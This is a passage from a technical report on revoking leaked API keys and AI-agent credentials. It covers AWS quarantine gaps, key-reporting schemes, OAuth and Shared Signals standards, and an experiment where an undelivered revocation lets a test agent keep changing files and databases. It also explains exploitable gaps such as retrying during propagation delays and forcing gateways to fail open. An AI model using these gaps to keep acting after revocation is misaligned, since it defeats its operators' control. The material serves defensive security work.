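The policy has almost a hundred entries for blocked actions. A quarantined user cannot start servers, create new users or keys, or read or delete files in S3, AWS's storage service. The policy also blocks calls to AI models through Bedrock, AWS's model service, so a thief cannot use the key to run models at the owner's expense. The user cannot delete or deactivate access keys either. This prevents a thief from locking out the owner, but it also means an agent cannot remove its own leaked key, and the owner has to do so from another identity.

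AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraudulent charges without affecting existing resources. Servers that are already running stay up, but an agent using the quarantined key will fail the next time it reads a file from S3 or calls a model through Bedrock.

Every action missing from the list stays as it was, and some of those actions are dangerous. If the user had the necessary permissions before the leak, a thief can still:

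- write files to S3, and so overwrite existing ones, even though the policy blocks deletion;
- read databases in DynamoDB and credentials in Secrets Manager, since the policy has no entries for either service;
- take on a cloud role, which has permissions of its own that the quarantine does not restrict.

The last of these matters most for the coding agent in the first section, which assumes a role to deploy its program. A thief with that agent's key could still assume that role after AWS had quarantined the user.

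The policy also cannot be attached when the leaked key is a root key, which belongs to the account as a whole and can do anything in it. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that about one in six of the working AWS keys its scanners had found in public places were root keys (10,625 of 64,024).

The third option is to notify the customer and leave the key working. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, tells customers about a leaked key through Slack, by email or by an automatic message to their own software. Revocation could be as fast as with Buildkite's approach if the customer's software revokes the key when the automatic message arrives. With Slack or email, the key works until somebody reads the notice and acts on it.

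### Which response costs least

The best response to a leaked key depends on how much harm a thief would do and how much revocation would disrupt. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a thief will use the key before its owner responds to a notice, and that the theft would cost $10,000. Sending only a notice then has an expected cost of $3,000. Revoking the key prevents the theft but causes an outage. Suppose also that quarantine prevents 80 per cent of the harm and causes half as much disruption as revocation.

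| Cost of a full outage | Notice only | Quarantine | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,600 | $6,000 |

Revocation is cheapest when little depends on the key, and quarantine is cheapest in the middle row. Notifying the owner is cheapest only when an outage would be very expensive, and even then it relies on the owner to act. The poor response to GitGuardian's warnings about leaked private keys suggests many owners won't respond.

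Truffle Security's data suggest that revoking a typical leaked AWS key would break very little. Median spending in July 2026 was three cents among the accounts whose costs it could read, and Truffle concludes that most of these keys belong to abandoned experiments. But 50 of the accounts spent more than $1,000 that month, and an outage in one of those could be serious. An issuer can see how heavily a customer uses a key, so it could reasonably revoke idle keys at once and quarantine the busy ones.

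Quarantine is meant to give the owner time to replace the key, but some owners never do. In August 2026 Truffle retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88 per cent still worked. At least 929 of the working keys belonged to users whom AWS had quarantined. The real number may be much higher, because Truffle could read the permissions of only 1,157 of the 7,590 users it checked. Of those 1,157 users, 976 had full administrator access, so at least 748 must have been quarantined users with that access. A thief with one of these users' keys could do anything in the account that the quarantine does not specifically block.

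Of the quarantined users, 112 had the original version of the policy, which AWS (2020) created in August 2020 and has not edited since. AWS stopped applying this version in 2023, so these keys had been quarantined for about three years or more. This version is older than Bedrock, so it cannot block Bedrock's models.

Truffle sells a tool for investigating leaked AWS keys and published these figures to launch it. The figures don't measure how often quarantine works, because the 929 exclude owners who responded by deleting the key. They show that a quarantined key can remain usable for years if AWS waits for the owner to disable it.

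### What AI companies do with leaked keys

Keys for AI models also leak on ordinary websites, which GitHub does not scan. KeyDrop, a project started by the security researcher Silas Cutler, searches the internet for exposed API keys and tries to report them to their issuers. According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, the project had found 4,700 copies of 103 different OpenAI keys by September 2025, an average of about 46 copies per key.

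OpenAI accepts reports of leaked keys through an online form and allows anonymous submissions, which some researchers prefer. KeyDrop has also worked with OpenAI, Google and the payments company Stripe to report keys automatically. Consumer Reports does not describe what OpenAI or Google does with a key after receiving a report, and it does not discuss Anthropic. How long a leaked key stays usable depends partly on whether the company revokes it after a report or only emails the customer.

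AWS is more explicit about model access, because its published quarantine policy names the Bedrock calls it blocks. After concerns about keys for Google's Gemini models, the security company Aikido found that even a deleted Google key can keep working for a time, a delay covered in the next section.

### Reports from other finders

Many issuers still require anyone who finds a leaked key to report it by email. According to Consumer Reports, Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal have no API for reporting exposed keys. Amazon takes reports by email and Microsoft through a web portal. An AWS spokesperson told Consumer Reports that the company investigates every report and quickly takes any necessary action, such as quarantine. Even so, a researcher with 500 keys from 20 issuers has to sort them, find 20 contacts and follow 20 procedures, and the issuers have to separate genuine reports from spam.

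KeyDrop proposes that each issuer offer an address that accepts a key and enough information to verify the leak. The issuer would still decide how to respond, and might leave a key working for a while if a live service depends on it. Cutler expects that issuers would receive far more reports this way, partly because other researchers already find stolen keys in criminals' chat groups and in data taken by malware.

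GitHub's *Secret scanning* describes a button, introduced as a public beta, that lets people who receive an alert about a GitHub personal access token report it as compromised. GitHub then treats the token like a publicly leaked one, revokes it and emails the owner. This helps in private repositories, where the person handling the alert may not own the token and would otherwise have to find the owner. GitHub recommends contacting the owner first if possible, and rotating the token before reporting it so that nothing breaks. Both steps take time, so they make more sense for a token in a small private repository than for one that a thief may already have.

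### Revocation by whoever holds the key

A simpler rule would be to let anyone who has a key revoke it. The identity software company Ory has built this into Talos, which API Evangelist's *Ory Talos Puts API Key Management Back in Your Hands* (2026) describes as an open-source server for issuing, checking and managing API keys for people, services and, increasingly, AI agents. Most management tasks in Talos require administrator access, but according to Ory's *Self-revocation*, anyone can send the server a complete key and have it revoked immediately.

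The sender can also give a reason, such as a leak or a replacement key. Talos rejects the reason "privilege withdrawn" because only an administrator can withdraw someone's privileges. A company can run self-revocation on a separate public server, so that finders can reach it while the administrators' functions stay off the public network.

The argument for this rule is that anyone who holds an API key can already do everything the key permits, so letting them revoke it only adds the ability to cause an outage. A thief who wants to keep using the key has no reason to revoke it, but an attacker who wants to cause an outage does, as the section on the abuse of revocation explains.

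Self-revocation is better suited to stolen keys than to misbehaving agents. Self-revocation in Talos requires only the full key, which is all that someone who finds a leaked key has. Someone investigating a misbehaving agent often has only the key's identifier, because well-designed logs record which key made a request without recording the secret itself. Talos also lets an administrator revoke a key by its identifier, which is more useful in that case. Ory also suggests self-revocation for software that detects unusual activity, but such software would need access to the full keys, and its own store of them would then be worth stealing.

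Neither route can disable the self-contained tokens that Talos derives from a key, including any that an agent has passed to a sub-agent.

Any company can run its own copy of Talos, so a stranger who finds a leaked key must also work out which company issued it and which server accepts that company's revocations.

### The Open Revocable Key Standard

Honea's September 2026 proposal, *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, would put that information in the key. Its goal is for every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". According to OffSeq's summary, also titled *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), Honea's Open Revocable Key Standard (ORKS) would work as follows.

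Each key would contain its issuer's name. A scanner that found a key would read the name, look in a standard place for the address where the issuer accepts revocation requests, and send the key there. The scanner would not need an account with the issuer or any other proof of identity, because the key would be enough. Any scanner could do this for any issuer that followed the standard, whereas GitHub's programme needs an arrangement between GitHub and each company.

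ORKS also has a quarantine mode, which is optional for issuers. A report would at first only restrict the key, and the issuer would notify the owner before revoking it completely. This is presumably what "dying" allows for. Quarantine reduces the harm from a false or malicious report, but AWS's experience suggests that complete revocation needs a deadline, or some keys will stay in quarantine for years.

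Finally, a key would have declared limits, such as an expiry date or a list of the network addresses it works from. These limits would reduce the harm even if nobody reported the leak. For example, a thief who copied an agent's key from a public file could not use it from an address not on the list.

The sixty seconds start when someone finds the key, so the goal does not cover detection. In the first section's invented example, detection took 360 minutes and the remaining steps took 101. Cutting those 101 minutes to one would shorten the exposure window by 22 per cent, from 461 minutes to 361. The percentage reduction would be much greater for a key that GitHub finds soon after the commit. Meeting the goal would not help if a thief found the key first, as may have happened in the ARTEX theft that Microsoft described.

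Putting the issuer's name in the key also helps thieves, who would immediately know where to use it. This adds little risk for keys that already have a recognisable prefix, but a significant risk for keys that currently look like random text.

In September, OffSeq described ORKS as a draft published on GitHub for comment, not yet a deployed standard. Its effect will depend on whether issuers change their keys and whether scanner operators add support for sending the reports. Neither group has much reason to go first, because adopting ORKS brings little or no benefit until the other group does too. GitHub could break this deadlock by adding ORKS alongside its partner programme, since it already finds leaked keys.

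### Leaks that no issuer hears about

Some keys have no recognisable format. Keys from Paddle, a payments company, used to be plain strings of 50 characters. Paddle now starts its live keys with "pdl_live_apikey_", which a scanner can easily search for. The prefix doesn't help scanners find keys issued before the change, which had full access to the customer's account and no expiry date.

Generic secrets are harder still because a scanner may correctly identify a string as a password without showing what it opens, which leaves no known issuer to notify. The password for a company's own database has no outside issuer, and only the company can change it.

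When GitHub recognises a leaked key in a public repository, it reports the key to the issuer only if the issuer has joined its partner programme. Otherwise, it alerts the repository's users, who may include the person who published the key by mistake. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* announced new detectors for keys from two companies, Resend and APIclub, but named only Resend as a new partner.

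GitHub can also miss leaks from services that need two credentials together, such as an identifier and a secret. It sends an alert only if it finds both in the same file, because one is useless without the other and reporting it alone would cause many false alarms. But a developer may keep the identifier in one file and the secret in another. An attack agent that reads the whole repository can put the two together, and GitHub will not have alerted the issuer to either.

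Many keys also leak in places that GitHub does not scan. The largest source in Truffle Security's study was the AI platform Hugging Face, where 3,394 public datasets contained 8,482 different working AWS keys. Most of these datasets are copies of public code repackaged for training AI models, and thousands of projects may download them. Truffle also found keys in build server logs and in Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program and its files. A developer can leak a key in an image by copying the whole project folder into it when only the web pages are needed.

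Copies of a leaked key matter little once the issuer has revoked it, but they remain a serious risk if the owner responded to the first warning only by deleting the file. Of the AWS keys Truffle found, 43 per cent appeared more than once across repositories, datasets and images, and the owner of a public repository cannot remove a key from a dataset that strangers have already downloaded.

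## How a revocation reaches the services that accept the credential

After an issuer revokes a credential in its own records, the change still has to reach every service that accepts the credential. With many API keys, the issuer runs the only such service, so the change only has to reach the issuer's other servers. But services at several companies may accept the same OAuth access token. Agents also often reach their tools through tool gateways, servers that allow or refuse each call, and a gateway may keep its own copy of an agent's permissions, which the change must also reach.

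### Asking the issuer or checking locally

A service that checks a token with the issuer on every call refuses it as soon as it is revoked, but each call takes longer, and the service cannot check any tokens while the issuer is unreachable. A service that checks self-contained tokens locally avoids both problems, but it may accept a revoked token until that token expires.

A service can also ask once and reuse the answer for a while, which is called caching. Suppose a service asks about a token at noon, learns that it is valid and caches that answer for 60 seconds. If the issuer revokes the token one second after noon, the service will keep accepting it for another 59 seconds.

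| How the service checks | Longest time a revoked token still works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer on every call | Almost none, once the issuer's own servers agree | Slower calls, and no checks if the issuer is down |
| Caches the issuer's answer for C seconds | C seconds, or until expiry if that is sooner | Outdated answers |
| Downloads a list of revoked tokens every P seconds | P seconds plus the download time, or until expiry if that is sooner | Downloads continue when nothing has changed |
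| Receives a notice of each revocation | The time to deliver and act on the notice, or until expiry if the notice is lost | Every service needs a working connection |
| Checks only the signature and expiry date | The rest of the token's lifetime | Nobody can stop the token early |

If an agent makes five calls a second, a service that checks the credential with the issuer on every call sends 300 queries a minute. Caching each response for 60 seconds reduces that to about one query a minute, but the agent could make up to 300 more calls after the revocation. If the service checks only the token's signature and the token expires in an hour, the agent could make 18,000 more calls.

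The exposure window lasts until the slowest service refuses the token, so caches at several services add up to a longer average wait. If the issuer revokes a token at a random moment, one busy service with a 60-second cache will accept it for another 30 seconds on average. For n busy services whose caches refresh at unrelated times, the average wait for the last one is:

C × n / (n + 1)

With eight services and a 60-second cache, the last service stops accepting a revoked credential after about 53 seconds on average. An operator with many services should plan for the worst case, because the average is close to it.

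Delegation adds another choice between online and local checks. South describes a central arrangement, called token exchange, in which an agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for each sub-agent. This makes revocation simpler, but the agent has to wait for the server every time it delegates. With formats such as macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can make a narrower token offline, which is faster but leaves revocation unsolved.

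*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* favors online checks because agents nearly always have a network connection. In its example, a coordinating agent plans a holiday and delegates the flights to another agent. If the user revokes the coordinator's token, an airline that follows the chain of grants back to the user will find the revocation and can refuse the flight agent too. The airline may have to check several grants for one booking. If each check took 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), checking three grants one after another would add 150 milliseconds to the call.

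### Delays inside a large provider

Even a service that checks with the issuer on every call can get an outdated answer. A large issuer keeps copies of its credential records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. This could explain why a deleted Google key can keep working for a time, as the security company Aikido found. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, notes that some servers may have received a revocation while others have not. It says implementers should minimise the delay but sets no limit on it.

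A thief can exploit such a delay by retrying. Suppose 95 per cent of a provider's servers have received the revocation and each request goes to a random server. A single request has a 5 per cent chance of success. An agent making five requests a second would send 50 in ten seconds. If the share of updated servers stays the same during that time, the chance that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

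A single refusal of a revoked key doesn't show that every server will refuse it. To measure a provider's delay, an operator can create a harmless key, delete it and keep sending requests from several regions. The delay is at least the time between the deletion and the last accepted request, and repeating the test shows how much it varies.

### What the issuer's reply confirms

To revoke an OAuth token, an application sends the token and its own credentials to the authorization server. The server checks that it issued the token to that application, invalidates the token and replies with status code 200. If the application has a client secret, the credentials must include it, so a stranger who finds only the token cannot revoke it this way. Ory's Talos, by contrast, accepts a revocation from anyone who has the complete key.

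The server also replies with 200 if the token was already invalid, because the application has nothing left to do. This can mislead an operator in an emergency. If the operator pastes in a token with one character missing, the server may return 200 while the real token keeps working.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. When an operator revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same authorisation, if it can. If the operator revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use it to get a new access token. An operator who wants to stop an agent should therefore revoke the refresh token first.

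The 200 response confirms that the issuer has updated its records, but a service that checks self-contained tokens locally never consults those records. When the standard was published, issuers had no standardised way to notify such a service. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure mainly for routine events, such as a user logging out or removing an application, and did not present it as a defence against token theft.

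*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised how a service asks the issuer about a token. The service sends the token, and the issuer replies with a field called "active". If the field is true, it generally means that the issuer created the token and that the token has neither expired nor been revoked. If it is false, the token may be expired, revoked or unknown, or the service may have no right to ask about it. The issuer should not say which, to avoid revealing too much about its records.

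A service may cache the answer, but not past the expiry date if the issuer included one. Richer leaves the caching period to the system's designers and says that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. Only the service that asked receives an answer of "false", which reflects the issuer's view at that moment. Another service with an older cached answer may still be accepting the token.

Both standards deal with one token at a time, which is awkward for an operator who does not know which tokens an agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) instead proposes a single request that names a user. The authorization server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because it may be impossible with self-contained tokens.

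The server replies with the code 204, which means only that revocation has begun. It may send another message when revocation is complete. For an agent that uses a person's login, one request would revoke the tokens even if the operator has no list of them, but it would also log the person out on every device. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, so operators cannot assume that an issuer supports it.

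### Notices of revocation

An issuer can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to ask. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for sharing security events between organisations. One of them, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), defines how a transmitter, such as an issuer, sends events to a receiver, such as a company that accepts the issuer's tokens. An event can identify a single self-contained token by its issuer and ID.

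*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which can concern "robotic" users as well as human ones. A "session revoked" event reports that a login session has ended early. A "credential change" event reports that somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The standard list of credential types for this event includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, so two companies that wanted to report changes to API keys would first have to agree on a name for that type.

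An event can include both the time of the revocation and the time the transmitter created the message, which lets the receiver measure part of the delay. In one of the profile's invented examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart, which illustrates that a notice can already be minutes old when it leaves the transmitter.

The transmitter can push each event to the receiver as it happens. Under *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues), the receiver checks that the event is genuine, stores it and immediately replies with the code 202. It should leave any further processing until after the reply, so that the transmitter does not have to wait. A 202 therefore means that the receiver has stored the event, but does not show whether anyone has lost access.

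The receiver may not act on the notice. Backman and colleagues explain that events are "not commands", and that receivers may ignore events that aren't relevant to them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether the receiver must enforce an event or can treat it only as information. An issuer that relies on these events to stop an agent therefore needs to agree with each receiver on how it will respond. South points to a newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, that lets an issuer send a direct instruction to end a user's session.

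Notices can also be lost. A transmitter should hold events while a connection is paused, but it may drop some of them, and it keeps none if the connection is disabled. Either side can test a connection with a verification event. The receiver's acknowledgement shows that messages arrive and that the receiver can check their signatures, but not that it would enforce a revocation.

*Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, describes an alternative in which the receiver regularly asks for waiting events. The worst-case delay then includes the time between two requests. Polling makes sense for a receiver that cannot accept incoming connections, such as one behind a company firewall.

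Companies are still working out how to make their products work together. They first tested their products against the final specifications in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A further specification, meant to help with this, went back for changes in September 2026, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

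### Six stages of a revocation

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path from the issuer to the agent's tools into six stages. The last column of this table matches these stages to the replies described above.

| Stage | What has happened | Reply that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | A 200 to an OAuth revocation request, if the token was correct |
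| C1 | The transmitter has stored a signed notice for delivery | None |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | A 202 to a pushed event |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The same 202, if the receiver follows the standard |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the block and sent a receipt | None |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period | None |

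Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

Here e is the authority that the issuer has revoked, G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept e, and W is the observation period. The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they only show progress. The result applies only to the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed in advance. If the operator forgot to list a gateway, the revocation could count as complete while the agent was still using the revoked authority there.

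C5 is necessary because a gateway's receipt shows only that the gateway has stored the block. An agent may have acted before the block arrived, or a tool may still carry out work it queued earlier (see the section on kill switches). To check C5, the operator has to inspect the files or database directly instead of relying on the gateway's response.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies this definition and compared it with two simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 classified all eight as complete, and one that stopped at C4 classified six as complete. The C4 rule was wrong about five of those six. In three, the agent's calls had got through; in one, the observation period was still open; and in one, there was no evidence about effects. The full definition classified all eight correctly. Liu and colleagues designed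 the cases around their own definition, so the results show how the rules differ but not how often they would fail in practice.

The monitor also takes time to collect its evidence. With 1,024 gateways, it needed 3.8 seconds to record all the receipts because it saved them one at a time. That would be a large part of an exposure window measured in seconds rather than hours. Liu and colleagues suggest saving the receipts in batches.

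### Why receipt cannot prove enforcement

Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from C0 to C3 alone whether a revocation is complete. The proof compares two possible situations:

1. The issuer revokes an agent's authority, and the receiver acknowledges and stores the notice. It passes the notice to every gateway, and they refuse all the agent's calls.
2. The issuer and receiver do exactly the same things, but the connection from the receiver to one gateway fails. That gateway still has the old permissions and lets a call through.

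The evidence from C0 to C3 is identical in both situations, but "complete" is the correct answer only in the first. Any rule that answers "complete" or "not complete" from this evidence must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

The argument applies to any system in which the last step can fail unnoticed, unless the system guarantees delivery within a fixed time or its gateways refuse all calls when they lose contact with the issuer. It does not show how often the last step fails.

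### The test on 16 hosts

Liu and colleagues then created this failure on 16 AWS servers. Eight were tool gateways. Another ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, as the issuer. It sent "session revoked" events to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver had to pass the events on to four of the gateways. The remaining servers held Keycloak's database, the files and database that the calls would change, and the programs that sent the calls and created the fault.

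The test used 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. Each round had three phases, and in each phase Keycloak ended a real login session before the calls began. In the normal phase everything worked. In the fault phase a network rule stopped receiver B from contacting its gateways, while all other traffic continued. In the recovery phase the researchers removed the rule and waited for B's gateways to confirm the block. The order of the normal and fault phases alternated from round to round, and recovery always followed the fault phase.

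In the fault phase, receiver B replied with 202 and stored the notice every time, so the revocation appeared to have arrived. But B's four gateways never received it and let through all 112 of their calls, 49.78 per cent of the calls in that phase, and all 112 took effect. Receiver A's gateways refused their 113 calls. No calls got through in the normal and recovery phases.

| Phase | Calls in 30 rounds | Calls allowed | Files and rows created |
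|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers repeated all 30 rounds on another 16 servers and got identical numbers. The calls were refused before the fault and again after it, so the missing link between B and its gateways convincingly explains what happened during the fault.

The figure of 49.78 per cent follows from how the researchers divided 225 calls among eight gateways. Each gateway received 28 calls, except one of A's, which received 29, so A's four gateways received 113 calls and B's four received 112. The same fault would have let through 12 per cent of the calls if B had been responsible for only one gateway with 28 calls, and 87 per cent if it had been responsible for seven. None of these percentages estimates how often real systems fail, and repeating the test could not provide such an estimate,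 because the researchers caused the fault every time.

A smaller test with different software also let through 112 of 225 calls, but the matching number is a coincidence of the set-up. One policy engine, a program that decides which calls to allow, handled the 112 file calls, and another handled the 113 database calls. The researchers cut off the engine for files. The test still suggests that the problem isn't specific to the researchers' own gateway software.

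### What a live agent did

The calls in the 16-host test came from a fixed list. A real agent reacts to what happens, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that use MCP tools. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They gave it ten tasks involving files or databases and revoked its access just after its first tool call, before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with a working revocation and twice with one that the receiver stored but did not pass on.

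| | Working revocation | Revocation stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

After a successful revocation, the agent made about two more calls per active run, and the gateways refused them all. After a failed one, it made about 19, because it could carry on with its task. The 145 changes came from 16 runs. In two other runs, the agent made more calls but changed nothing.

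The difference between 31 and 344 therefore reflects both how the agent reacted to being refused and how many chances it had to act. An agent that kept retrying would make more calls after a working revocation, and one with a shorter task would make fewer after a failed one. Counting 20 further runs without revocation, the agent succeeded in only 4 of 60. A more capable agent might have done more with the same access, or looked for another credential after the first refusal.

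The test confirms that the fault can affect a live agent. It does not establish a general rate of harm, because all 60 runs used the same model and the same ten tasks on one host.

### Repairing a failed delivery

Resending the notice would fix the fault in these tests, but nothing prompts the transmitter to do so. Under the push standard, a receiver must not rely on getting an event again after acknowledging it. Liu and colleagues found that polling can deliver revocations, but it could not recover an event the receiver had already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer listed it as waiting. They suggest keeping each notice open until the gateways confirm that they have enforced the revocation, or giving gateways another source they can read directly.

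Researchers compared ways of sending revocations to gateways in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When the simulated operator withheld notices from a fifth of the gateways, pushed notices alone reached only the other 80 per cent. Two designs reached every gateway within the researchers' limits for cost and reliability. In the first, gateways read a signed log of revocations every ten seconds, and each gateway allowed about 51 calls after the revocation. The second combined pushed notices with repair between gateways and a readable log. Each gateway then allowed only 0.9 calls, but the design needed eight messages per gateway instead of six.

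When the operator withheld notices from half the gateways, the repair design allowed 1.7 calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 messages they had set in advance. An operator who can handle the extra messages might reasonably choose the repair design anyway, since reading the log allowed about 51 calls. These results come from simplified models, so they are better evidence about the trade-off than about any particular product.

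### When a service is cut off

A gateway that has lost its connection cannot receive revocations, so its operator must decide beforehand how it will handle calls it cannot check. A gateway that fails closed refuses all of them, including those from legitimate agents. A gateway that fails open keeps accepting credentials, including any that the issuer has revoked since the connection broke.

Liu and colleagues modelled failing closed and failing open for gateways that check each request online. With a fifth of the gateways cut off, failing closed blocked a fifth of legitimate use. Failing open avoided that loss but let revoked credentials through. Under either rule, the online checks took 600 messages per gateway, 100 times as many as reading the log.

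The better rule depends partly on how likely a revocation is during an outage. Suppose a gateway loses contact with the issuer for ten minutes, and the issuer revokes one of its agents' credentials about once a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the chance of a revocation during the outage is about 1 in 1,000. Failing closed would be worthwhile only if accepting a revoked credential did about 1,000 times as much harm as refusing everyone for ten minutes. That might be true of an agent that can transfer a company's money, but almost certainly not of one that searches public documents.

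This calculation assumes that the outage and the revocation are unrelated. But an attacker with a stolen credential has a reason to cut the gateway off just before the issuer revokes the credential, and a gateway that fails open would then keep accepting it. If the gateway fails closed, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can stop every agent by breaking one connection.

An operator can apply different rules to different calls. A gateway that loses contact could keep allowing agents to read ordinary files while refusing payments and deletions. It could also accept cached answers for a few minutes and then refuse everything, which limits both the outage and how long a revoked credential keeps working. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until the gateways' receipts arrive, checking each call online or ending the affected part of the task. Short-lived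 credentials and regular heartbeat messages, which the next section covers, also limit how long a revoked credential works, and they don't require the issuer to reach the gateway.

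## Rotation, short lifetimes and credentials that need constant renewal

Delivering revocations quickly doesn't help if owners never revoke their keys, and most of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked four years later. The common explanation is that owners don't know what depends on a key. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes GitGuardian's products, describes how this holds up revocation in a company. A security engineer can see that a leaked key works and is dangerous, but can't tell which programs use it. The developers who could find out have other work to do, and the alert they receive contains little more than a file path and the type of key. In a large company, one team monitors the code, another manages the identities that hold keys, and a third runs the vaults that store them,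 so each team has only part of the information.

The person deciding also weighs an outage that would be immediate and obviously their fault against a theft that may never happen.

This explains delays with busy keys better than delays with idle ones, such as the keys from abandoned experiments in Truffle Security's data. Many of those probably remain valid because nobody looks after them any more.

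### A planned rotation

If nobody has stolen a key, an operator can replace it without an outage by keeping the old key valid for a while after issuing the new one. If three agents share the key, for example, each can switch to the new one while the old one still works.

1. Create: the operator asks Acme for a second key with the same permissions. Both keys now work.
2. Distribute: the operator gives the new key to all three agents. The Hacker News article recommends putting it in a vault and changing each program to fetch it from there, so that the next rotation needs a change in only one place.
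3. Confirm use: the operator checks that every agent has switched. An agent that read the old key when it started may keep using it until somebody restarts it.
4. Disable: the operator turns off the old key but keeps its record at Acme, so that it can be turned on again if something breaks.
5. Delete: after a quiet period, the operator deletes the old key and tests that Acme refuses it.

Some issuers cannot turn a key off temporarily. The last two steps then become one step that the operator cannot undo, so the third step matters more.

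The third step is the hardest, because a program that rarely runs is easy to miss. Suppose a fourth program uses the Acme key once every 30 days to prepare a report, and the operator has forgotten about it. If the operator watches the old key for a week, the chance of seeing that program use it is only 7 in 30, or about 23 per cent. The operator would need to watch for 30 days to be sure of seeing it.

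### An emergency rotation

A month of overlap between the old and new keys is harmless if the old key is still secret, but a thief who has the old key can use it until the overlap ends.

Suppose a thief steals a key. If the operator takes three hours to give every program a new key, then monitors the old one for a day before disabling it, the thief keeps access for 27 hours. If the operator revokes the old key first, the thief loses access at once, but some programs will be down for up to three hours. Distributing new keys in five minutes would cut that downtime to five minutes at most, which is a good reason to store keys in a vault and practise rotation before an emergency.

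An article in The Hacker News advises owners of leaked keys to "Revoke last, never first". That is sensible for a key in a private repository that few people can read, but it is bad advice for a key on a public page, because Microsoft has seen an attack agent go from searching for a key to stealing data in five minutes.

Overlap is even more dangerous when the stolen credential can be used to read other credentials, as an attack on Trivy showed. Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses, and many companies run it on their build servers. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged token from the project's automated build system in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials.

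On 19 March the attackers returned with credentials that still worked. They published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub Action to code that stole credentials from build servers. The malicious files stayed available for three to twelve hours, depending on the component.

*Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the project maintainers' GitHub advisory, explains how this could have happened. The rotation took a few days, and the team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets as the team stored them. Aqua's slightly different account describes the rotation as incomplete, which suggests that the team missed some credentials altogether. Microsoft also traces the March attack to an earlier incident that the team had not fully cleaned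 up. The published evidence doesn't settle whether the team was too slow, overlooked something, or both.

The attackers gained access again on 22 March, published two malicious Docker images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The maintainers' advisory attributes the images to separately stolen credentials for Docker Hub, the site that distributes them.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking every credential at once and only then issuing replacements. This reverses the order of a planned rotation, and is better when a thief may be able to read the replacements. It also requires a complete list of credentials, which many organisations don't have. An operator who can't revoke everything together should at least start with the credentials that can read or create others. A thief with access to the vault can undo the whole rotation, which is worse than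 running up a bill with a stolen model API key.

### Two attacks on one Microsoft project

The durabletask project, a Microsoft package that Python programs use to run long tasks, also suffered two attacks within 17 days in May and June 2026. Several outside researchers blamed an incomplete credential rotation.

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. On 19 May attackers uploaded three malicious versions of the package to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. A stolen publishing token let them bypass Microsoft's build system. Somebody reported the malicious versions 95 minutes after the first upload, and Microsoft confirmed their removal ten minutes later. Until then, the malicious versions could steal cloud credentials and the settings of more than 90 developer tools from any Linux machine that ran them.

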